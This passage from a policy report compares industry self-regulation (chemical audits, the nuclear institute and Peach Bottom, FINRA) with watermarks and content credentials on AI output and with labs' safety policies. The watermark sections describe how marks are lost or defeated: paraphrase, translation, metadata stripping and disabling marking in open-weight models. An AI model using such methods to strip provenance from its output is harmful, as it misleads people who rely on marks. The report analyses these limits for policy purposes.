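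The association launched certification of the whole system in 2005 and required every member to complete an outside audit by the end of 2007, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Independent auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they do not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

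King thought the industry had responded constructively after some initial resistance. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited newer research that found members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he and his colleagues published that research in 2005, the year certification began, so it cannot show what the audits achieved.

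Vidovic and colleagues compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. In their draft, emissions at members' plants fell relative to the others, though the yearly rate of decline did not change. But in the final version, published under the same title in 2019, they studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

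These results do not prove that the audits were useless, because serious accidents are rare and even a worthwhile reduction might be hard to detect. The auditors were also checking management systems, and a company with modest goals can still have an excellent system for reviewing them.

Meanwhile, the share of Responsible Care's original required activities that government rules also covered rose from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002. Non-members then had to do most of what members had promised, so certification had less room to make members behave differently.

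## Nuclear plants and stockbrokers: self-regulation with the state behind it

American nuclear utilities set up a much stricter scheme than the chemical industry's, also after an accident. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit body whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives.

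Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how the industry changed. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the utilities united against what he calls "a mutual internal threat", the unsafe companies among them. Chemical companies had the same worry after Bhopal. But most electric utilities were then regional monopolies, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less.

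### Inspections and grades

The institute inspects every nuclear site about once every two years. In 2011 there were 66 sites with 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the institute that year as a possible model for oil companies. About a third of a typical 20-person inspection team are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities for that one inspection and take home what they learn.

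The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on its report. Inspectors watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and, where possible, see the plant start up or shut down. They avoid checklists, which might encourage staff to tick boxes, and pay close attention to managers. This is expensive, partly because the institute matches industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or roughly $950,000 per reactor.

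Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. Once a year the institute's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. The head of a company with a 4 must explain it on the spot, and other companies may offer to lend staff. At a larger dinner the president names only the sites with a 1. A former executive compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

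The public never learns the grades. Secrecy presumably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors from other companies, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused the institute of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It also sees a possible conflict of interest, because the industry pays for the inspections. The institute does meet the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants.

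### An insurer that asks about membership

A utility that left the institute would have trouble insuring its reactors. A rule the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island requires a plant's owner to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for each reactor site, to pay for stabilising it and cleaning it up after an accident. Only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sold this cover when the NRC described the rule. It still insured essentially all American nuclear utility property in 2024, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

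The insurer requires its customers to be active members of the institute. A utility that leaves must tell the insurer promptly and show how it will arrange equally good oversight. No utility had left by 2011, and the oil spill commission expected that the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did. The insurer also charges less for plants with good grades, so members have a financial reason to improve as well as to stay.

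This insurer is a mutual company, owned by its customers. Utilities with safe plants therefore help pay for accidents at unsafe ones, which gives them a direct interest in keeping unsafe plants out. A utility also cannot easily escape the institute's penalties by quitting, because it could lose its insurance and so break the NRC's rules.

### Peach Bottom

The institute's hardest known case was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where the Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors. Zack Pate, the institute's president, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to a member of the company's board. The case is well documented because the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

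In December 1984 inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and that many managers were unwilling to correct their staff. The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". When the company's managers heard the results in January 1986, they were so defensive that Pate sent a special letter. In April, after operators made a mistake with the control rods that regulate a reactor's power, he went to Philadelphia to speak to the top executives in private.

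The regulator was meanwhile making similar complaints. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors. It also criticised management's defensive attitude. In October the institute inspected the plant again and saw enough improvement to raise its grade to 4. The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately in November.

The company had also hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. They saw operators behaving badly on shift and told managers, who did not solve the problem. The engineers then went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987 after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it had lost "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the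 plant safely.

The oil spill commission wrote that the institute's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators, and his version is more convincing because he had good reason to claim the credit but didn't. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for almost 15 months after its managers heard it had received one. The institute's inspectors had raised the grade less than six months before the NRC closed the plant. Inspectors who visit occasionally may miss what happens on an ordinary night shift, whereas the engineers were there every day.

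The company kept resisting after the shutdown. In April it asked the institute for a panel of five industry advisers, but in August it sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. Pate warned a committee of the company's board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC. He thought any improvements were unlikely to last, though, because head office had not changed its approach.

Senior managers still blamed the plant and its operators. When they gave that impression at a public meeting in September, NRC chairman Lando Zech rebuked them. His spokesman called the rebuke "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), a column of short news items. The institute inspected the plant again that month and lowered its grade back to 5. In October the chief executive asked the inspectors, in effect, why they were telling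 him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to let the institute read its interviews with staff about the sleeping, and agreed only when Pate insisted. One or more employees had described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others mentioned video games and rubber-band fights.

In a letter sent on 11 January 1988, Pate called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held senior management responsible. He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at head office. He also asked the company to share the letter with the NRC, the insurer and the other utilities that owned part of the plant. The institute could not dismiss anyone itself, but these organisations had more power over the company.

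When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues", though he accepted that management had failed. He resigned five days later, according to the nuclear safety campaign group TMIA (2019). Several other top executives lost their jobs.

For more than two years before the shutdown, the institute inspected, graded and warned the company, but this brought no lasting change. The insurer did not force changes either, although from November 1984 the company had authorised it to receive every inspection report. Once the NRC had closed the plant, the company needed permission to reopen it, and the institute's criticism became much harder to ignore. The NRC noted that the company's restart plan responded to the institute's findings as well as the NRC's own. The plant was still shut in October 1988, 19 months after the shutdown order.

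The institute probably had more influence over who lost their jobs than over whether the plant closed. Pate headed the industry's own organisation, so the company's board could hardly dismiss him as an official who did not understand nuclear power. According to the oil spill commission, the message within the industry afterwards was that the institute "has a great deal of clout".

### Who made the plants safer?

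American reactors became much safer in the three decades after Three Mile Island. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell significantly, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. As of 2011, no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s, but this is weaker evidence because the institute awards the grades itself.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to the institute. The NRC also reformed after the accident, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* partly credits those reforms with making nuclear power relatively safe. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also describes tougher regulation and enforcement, which lasted until Republicans in Congress attacked them in the 1990s. Utilities had a commercial reason to improve as well, since a reactor earns nothing while shut down.

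King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical scheme with non-members, but every nuclear utility belonged to the institute, so nobody can measure how similar plants would have done without it. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how the institute influenced managers, but they cannot separate its effect from the regulator's. The oil spill commission concluded that the institute "does appear to have helped".

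Electric utilities have done worse without a regulator behind them. They had a voluntary plan for managing ash from their coal-fired plants, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008, a dam holding ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. The accident makes it harder to attribute the nuclear industry's record to utilities being unusually good at regulating themselves, though one accident does not prove the plan was useless.

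### Stockbrokers who cannot leave

American stockbrokers regulate themselves through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that could serve as a model for a proposed AI standards body. Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong, so a firm that resigns, or that FINRA expels, has to leave that business. Such a penalty is far heavier for a broker than the one the six labs needed.

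According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), FINRA was formed in July 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers and the New York Stock Exchange merged their regulation of member firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, registers their staff and examines firms for breaches of its rules and federal securities law. It can fine, suspend or expel firms, and it publishes its disciplinary actions.

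The SEC, a government agency, oversees FINRA and must be sent any changes to FINRA's rules. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rules* (2026) describes a proposal on private sales of securities that FINRA submitted in January 2026. Brokers can also ask the SEC to review a penalty, so a firm that thinks its competitors have treated it unfairly can appeal to someone outside the industry.

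Because the law doesn't let firms leave or stay outside, the usual defector is a member that breaks the rules. But members can also try to weaken the body that regulates them, which critics call capture. In 1996 the SEC found that this had happened at the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq's market makers, the dealers who quote prices at which they will buy and sell shares, had gained undue influence over the association's regulatory work. The association had also failed to enforce some rules properly or investigate possible breaches of them. The SEC imposed 14 requirements, including independent board members, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) recounts.

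FINRA's board has since had more public members than industry members. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* counted 13 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, but argued that the industry still had substantial control. PIABA's members are lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so they have an interest in a tougher regulator.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that balance. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The smallest board allowed would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. FINRA argues that it needs more industry expertise and that the old conflict ended in 2006, when the association sold Nasdaq. It also points out that its professional staff control enforcement decisions and that the SEC still oversees it.

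The sale removed the conflict behind the 1996 case, but brokers would still be choosing policies for a body that can punish them. Industry control does not always lead to leniency, though. Utility executives dominate the nuclear institute's board, yet the institute was harsh with Philadelphia Electric. A serious accident at one nuclear plant would hurt every utility, whereas brokers can sometimes all profit from a weak rule at their customers' expense. Public governors matter more when lax enforcement does not hurt the members themselves.

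Critics also accuse FINRA of weak enforcement. Its strongest penalty, expulsion, is probably most credible against small firms, because expelling a very large one would disrupt many customers. An outside review in 2026 recommended changes to the enforcement process. Experts expected these to give firms more information, more chances to defend themselves and easier credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. The changes may make enforcement fairer, but they are unlikely to satisfy these critics.

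The SEC has also tried a much looser arrangement. In 2004 it backed a voluntary programme but left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. Some of them, including Bear Stearns, badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt their investments. In 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### What the inspectors need

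Both bodies know which firms they have to watch, because a firm needs a licence to run a reactor and must register to deal in securities with the public. There is no comparable list of everyone who sells synthetic DNA. Inspection is also practical in both industries, because nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, and brokers have to keep records of their trades.

Offshore oil companies are harder to inspect in this way because they move between sites and use many kinds of equipment. The oil spill commission also heard that these companies might not want inspectors from rivals to see their technology. Nuclear utilities had less reason to keep secrets from one another, since their designs were similar and few of them competed for customers.

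The nuclear institute keeps its grades secret so that utilities will admit their problems to one another, whereas FINRA disciplines firms publicly, which lets investors avoid those with bad records. Publishing a nuclear plant's grade would help people who live nearby less, because they can't choose a different plant, although they could use the grade to press for improvements. Secrecy also does less harm when a regulator can act on a serious problem, as the NRC finally did at Peach Bottom.

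Both bodies get much of their power from the fact that a firm can lose its licence. The oil spill commission thought the government could back a similar safety institute for oil drilling in the same way. Companies need a federal lease to drill offshore, and the government could make membership of the institute a condition of the lease.

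## Watermarks and content credentials on AI output

Anyone can run an image generator, so the people who do are harder to keep track of than nuclear utilities or stockbrokers. Many AI companies nevertheless put provenance marks on the pictures, recordings and, more recently, text that their models produce. Several companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would develop such marks, and marking stayed largely voluntary outside China until August 2026.

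As with DNA screening, the few customers who mean harm can go to a supplier without the safeguard.

### Signed notes and hidden patterns

A content credential is a note attached to a file that records which tool made the file and how people edited it afterwards. The tool's maker signs the note cryptographically, and any later change to the note invalidates the signature. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explains that people can remove a credential but cannot easily fake one. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Cameras and photo-editing programs use the same standard, so a credential may also show that a picture came from a camera.

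A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, but a trained detector can find the pattern. Google had used SynthID to watermark more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025 (Gowal, Bunel et al., *SynthID-Image*, 2025).

A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and when several words would do equally well, it uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method, which calculates that number from a secret key and the previous few words. The text looks normal to readers, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and test whether the words match it more often than expected by chance. Long passages are easier to identify because they contain more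 choices between equally good words, while a sum or a line of code may contain none.

Anyone with a program that supports C2PA can read a credential, but detecting a watermark requires the key or a detector from someone who has it. In October 2025 Google's checking service for image watermarks was open only to trusted testers. OpenAI has had a public checker for images since May 2026 and for audio since July, but it recognises only content from OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service for Claude's text.

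A newspaper that wants to know whether any AI wrote a text would therefore need a detector from every company, and the false alarms would add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of human writing, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will flag nearly 10 per cent of it.

Both metadata and watermarks can be lost. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig note in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). Image watermarks are more likely to survive ordinary handling online, but they carry less information. OpenAI uses both on its images for this reason, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Text watermarks are more fragile because people can reword or translate the text.

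### What a missing mark tells you

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 images online are AI-made, that generators that mark their output make 95 per cent of those 400, and that 90 per cent of marks survive until somebody checks. Then 380 AI images start with a mark, and 342 still have it when checked. The other 58 AI images are unmarked, 38 because they lost their mark and 20 because they never had one. The 600 real images are also unmarked, so about 9 per cent of unmarked images are AI-made (58 ÷ 658).

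Now suppose a company that makes a fifth of the AI images stops marking them. The remaining generators mark 300 images and 270 of the marks survive, which leaves 130 unmarked AI images alongside the 600 real ones. About 18 per cent of unmarked images (130 ÷ 730) are then AI-made, so a person who trusts a picture because it has no mark is twice as likely to be wrong as before the company stopped.

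Fewer images carry a mark after the same company defects, but all 270 that do are still AI-made. A mark still shows that an image is AI-made however many companies defect, but each defection makes a missing mark weaker evidence that an image is real.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage, meaning the share of AI images from generators that mark their output. The last column assumes that half of all marks survive.

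| AI images from generators that mark | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made, if 90% of marks survive | The same chance, if 50% survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 25% |
| 95% | 9% | 26% |
| 75% | 18% | 29% |
| 50% | 27% | 33% |
| 0% | 40% | 40% |

Losing half the marks as images are shared does more damage than having a company with a fifth of the market stop marking its images. If every generator marked its images but half the marks were lost, a quarter of unmarked images would still be AI-made. OpenAI's public checker gives no verdict on an image's origin when it finds no mark.

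A mark on text is weaker evidence than a mark on a picture, because text detectors make more mistakes. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own tests of a detector set to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked text. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of passages of roughly 150 words and 95 per cent of passages of roughly 300 words. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 per cent.

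Suppose a teacher uses this detector on 1,000 answers of about 150 words each, 100 of them copied from ChatGPT. It flags 80 of the copied answers and 9 of the 900 honest ones, so about one accusation in ten is false. If the copiers change a quarter of the words, it flags 17 copied answers and the same 9 honest ones, so more than a third of the accusations are false.

Even a correct detection proves only that a model generated or altered the text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish a passage Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited, and that an article written by a person will carry the watermark if Claude translated it.

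### People who want to deceive can choose their tool

The averages in the table cover all AI images, but most of these are illustrations, jokes and advertisements that are not meant as evidence. Suppose that 20 of the 400 are fakes meant to pass as photographs of real events. If their makers chose generators the way everyone else does, about 17 of the 20 would still carry a mark at 95 per cent coverage. If they all chose a generator that does not mark its images, none would. Both cases would give the same totals, 342 marked AI images and 58 unmarked ones, so a coverage figure of 95 per cent does not show whether most of the fakes would be caught or none.

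The 9 per cent figure also doesn't apply to a picture that somebody has reason to doubt. A newsroom might be looking at 40 dramatic photographs, 20 of them real and 20 of them those fakes. If none has a mark, checking for one doesn't change the even chance that any given picture is false.

Companies announce which of their AI products mark their output, and anyone can test a picture for a credential. DNA screening, by contrast, may get some help from buyers' uncertainty about which suppliers screen. A Brookings guide to watermarking concludes that the technique can realistically identify most output from popular models but will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

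Marks on AI images are still worth having, because many misleading pictures probably start as harmless ones. Someone makes an image as a joke with whatever tool is handy, and strangers share it as news. The person who made it had no reason to avoid a mark, so anyone who checks can find it.

Marking all AI output is very hard because the developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can mark all its output, but someone who runs a downloaded copy controls the software and can switch the marking off. Researchers, including some at Meta, have worked on watermarks that form as the model generates the image, which could help with open models.

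Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have used a free watermarking library with some of their popular open image models. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the library's watermark in six systems whose providers had not disclosed it, but not in many others that used the same developers' models. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so unmarked generators will remain available even if every lab marks its output from now on. Deception with unmarked images is therefore already possible, though a defecting lab would make it more convenient, and perhaps more convincing if its model is better than the free ones.

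### Which generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators in 2025, before any EU requirement to mark AI output took effect. They asked each generator for at least two pictures, including one of "A PhD student" and one obvious fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, credentials and watermarks, and read each company's documentation.

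The study found machine-readable marks on images from 19 of the 50 systems, or 38 per cent. Five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Companies that built their own models and offered them directly to users marked their output most often, at eight of ten. Six of the 15 services that openly used another company's model did so, as did three of the 15 that put their own brand on a model without naming it. Among ten systems on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, two marked their output, one of them only sometimes.

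Twelve systems relied on metadata, one of them alongside a watermark, but only five used C2PA. The other seven used plain metadata, which is easy to remove and, without C2PA's signature, easier to fake.

The 38 per cent may be too low, because outsiders cannot detect a secret watermark that a company does not disclose. It also counts generators rather than images. ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney all marked their images, and they surely produce far more than most of the apps that did not, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably much higher. But someone who wants to deceive needs only one suitable generator, so the number of generators matters more for assessing that risk. The study found 31 without a detectable mark, mostly near the top of ordinary search results.

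Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on their pictures, but five of those let users remove it, for example by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The other four, or 8 per cent of all the systems, always labelled their pictures.

### Why pictures came before text

Some customers must dislike visible labels, since companies can evidently charge to remove them. A hidden mark mostly avoids this problem. Large companies also have other reasons to mark pictures. Models get worse when they train on AI output, so developers benefit from recognising it. A company that also runs a social network may face liability under EU law for harmful content that spreads there. The largest companies therefore seem to have nearly enough reason of their own to put hidden marks on pictures, whatever rivals do. OpenAI began attaching credentials to its images in early 2024, when no rule required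 it. In May 2026 it added SynthID, a watermark from one of its main competitors.

Text was different, because OpenAI developed a watermark for it years before using one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the tool had been ready for about a year and that the company had debated it for about two. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper.

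OpenAI surveyed the public and its own users in April 2023. People around the world favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But 69 per cent of ChatGPT users thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark "and a rival didn't". Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes these figures from the *Journal* and concludes that marking text would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could use another model.

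The blog ayjay (2024) quotes another passage from the same article, which says that nearly a third of loyal users "would be turned off" by the technology and doesn't mention a rival. But the survey apparently asked only about the case where a rival doesn't watermark, so it can't separate users who dislike the watermark itself from those who would merely switch to an unmarked competitor. The first group might write more for themselves even if every company watermarked its output, while an agreement among all the companies would keep most of the second. Survey answers may also overstate how many people would leave.

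OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to its page on content sources. Its watermark survived light paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It might also stigmatise people who use AI to write in a language that is not their first. OpenAI had also dealt with images and audio first because it considered them more dangerous than text. These concerns are reasonable and fit the commercial explanation rather well, since a lab has little reason to be the only one using a watermark if honest customers resent it and cheats can remove it.

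An agreement to watermark text never got started, partly because OpenAI had to consider that rivals might not join, so there was no agreement for a company to leave.

### Text marking arrives with the law

The deadlock ended when the EU's AI Act began to require marks on AI-generated text in August 2026. Anthropic acted early, and Claude models launched since 2 August have marked their text from the first day. They do so worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. Anthropic also attaches C2PA credentials to supported image files.

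Some users were angry. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected that a writing tool should not give up "an iota of clarity" to hide clues about where the text came from. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature in the text. Anthropic replied that light proofreading leaves very few words that can carry the watermark, though a translation does carry it.

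The evidence on quality favours Anthropic. Google DeepMind had served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises comments by Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's marking code. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had agreed a threshold of 200 tokens with the big providers. But Daring Fireball's complaint was partly one of principle, which user ratings cannot settle.

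OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower plan. Over the following weeks, it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for users in the EU. Nothing changed by default outside the EU. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), text watermarking is still an early technology with significant limitations.

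OpenAI had raised most of the same limitations in 2024, so the law is the most likely reason it started marking its output. It told users that starting in one region would give it room to learn, which may well be true. Still, a company that saw no disadvantage in marking would have had less reason to limit it to the EU. Anthropic now marks its output worldwide, while OpenAI does so only in the EU. This is close to the situation described in OpenAI's survey, with OpenAI as the rival that leaves its output unmarked elsewhere.

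### Platforms cannot refuse what they cannot recognise

A mark helps an ordinary viewer only if the platform keeps and displays it. OpenAI asked platforms in 2024 to retain metadata. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a content credential to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from. The online publication Indicator audited 516 AI-made posts on five platforms the same autumn and found that about 30 per cent were correctly labelled.

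At that rate, viewers would see a label on 120 of the 400 AI images in the example. An unlabelled image would be AI-made about 32 per cent of the time (280 ÷ 880), not much lower than the 40 per cent if nobody marked anything. Platforms were therefore probably a bigger obstacle in 2025 than generators that did not mark their output.

Platforms have less incentive to label AI content than American television networks had to refuse liquor advertisements, which they kept off the air for years because beer earned them far more. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it, and platforms sell engagement to advertisers. Google, Meta and X also run their own generators, so although they might like their rivals' output labelled, they would have to label their own as well.

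A platform also cannot punish a generator that does not mark its images, because it cannot tell whether an unmarked picture came from a defector or from somebody's old camera. A television station, by contrast, could recognise a whiskey commercial at once and turn it away. With three-quarters of AI images coming from generators that mark, a platform that refused every unmarked picture would turn away 600 real images to stop 130 AI-made ones.

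App stores and websites that host models are better placed to enforce marking, because they deal with the generator itself. They can test whether an app marks its output and remove the app if it does not. Many of the unmarked services in the 2025 study were phone apps from Apple's store, so a marking rule there would cover developers who have no reputation to protect.

### Who has to do what

Three sets of rules now stand behind provenance marks. They differ mainly in what they ask of platforms.

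| Rules | Generators | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden metadata, since 1 September 2025 | Check for marks and label AI content, since the same date |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks on images, audio, video and text, since 2 August 2026 | No duty under this article to keep or show other companies' marks |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks on images, video and audio, and a free checking tool, since 2 August 2026 | Keep and show provenance data, from 1 January 2027 |

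China's measures are the broadest. Platforms must look for hidden labels and tell users when content is, or probably is, AI-generated. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling. Users can request a copy without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which offer an AI system, and deployers, which use one professionally. Providers must make their systems' output detectable by machine as AI-generated, with methods that are as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that deployers must label text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and that this duty does not apply if a person has properly reviewed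 the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Anthropic mentions a transition period for models launched before 2 August, and it was still adding watermarks to its older models that month. The period seems to have ended on 2 December 2026, when BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the marking duties applied from that day. The European Commission, however, dates the duties from 2 August.

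The EU also has a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, separate from its code for general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the law by following the code's measures, and the European Commission promises in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement will focus on whether they do. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the law and must persuade national authorities that its own methods are good enough, so it gains little by refusing.

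By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, but also Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI output carries a mark. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI were not on the list. Yet Rijsbosch and colleagues had found marks on all four companies' pictures in 2025, and Adobe helped to found C2PA. The four companies look more like Lenox's "loners" than like defectors, at least for pictures. The Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were also not on the list.

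The AI Act has a gap for open-weight models. Article 50 applies to systems, such as apps and websites, not the models underneath them. A small firm that builds an app on a free model is the provider and has to mark the output itself. Free software is not exempt, but a developer that only publishes a model has no duty under this article, nor does a private person who runs it at home. Regulators would also have to find the many small firms that offer unmarked apps. Of the 40 services in the 2025 study that came from search results and the App Store, only three had a provider in an EU country.

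California's law covers some of what EU law leaves out. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and does not cover text. Under a 2025 amendment, starting in January 2027, large platforms must not knowingly strip provenance data and must give users a way to see it. From the same date, websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer a generator that does not mark its output. The hosting rule targets the sites where most people get open models, but it cannot reach copies people already have.

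From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must let users attach a credential to the pictures they take. Signing real photographs avoids the defector problem, because a company that refuses to mark its AI images still cannot easily forge a camera's signature. A newsroom could then ask a source for a signed original instead of looking for signs of AI. For many years, though, most genuine pictures will come from older cameras or will have lost their credentials before reaching the viewer, so a missing signature will not show whether a photograph is real or fake.

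## Labs' own safety policies and what they say about rivals

Most leading AI labs publish a safety policy that sets out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

Each lab writes its own safety policy and can weaken it without having to quit a joint scheme. A policy may also contain a competitor clause, which makes the lab's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. One careless lab can therefore affect what the others require of themselves.

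### Thresholds, safeguards and pauses

The policies mostly consist of if-then rules. A lab describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It then sets out the safeguards such a model would need. If a model reaches that capability before the safeguards are ready, the lab stops training it or holds back its release.

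Anthropic named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, which mainly guards against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Programs called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards.

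Anthropic (2026) considers this part of the policy a success. The rule gave the company a reason to build better classifiers, and the burden was reasonable. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones.

Anthropic had trouble telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other labs and governments to act.

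A lab that judges its own models also has a reason to judge them leniently, because finding that a model has crossed a threshold can mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy.

### The exception for reckless rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the exception was narrow, covering only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if, for example, "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

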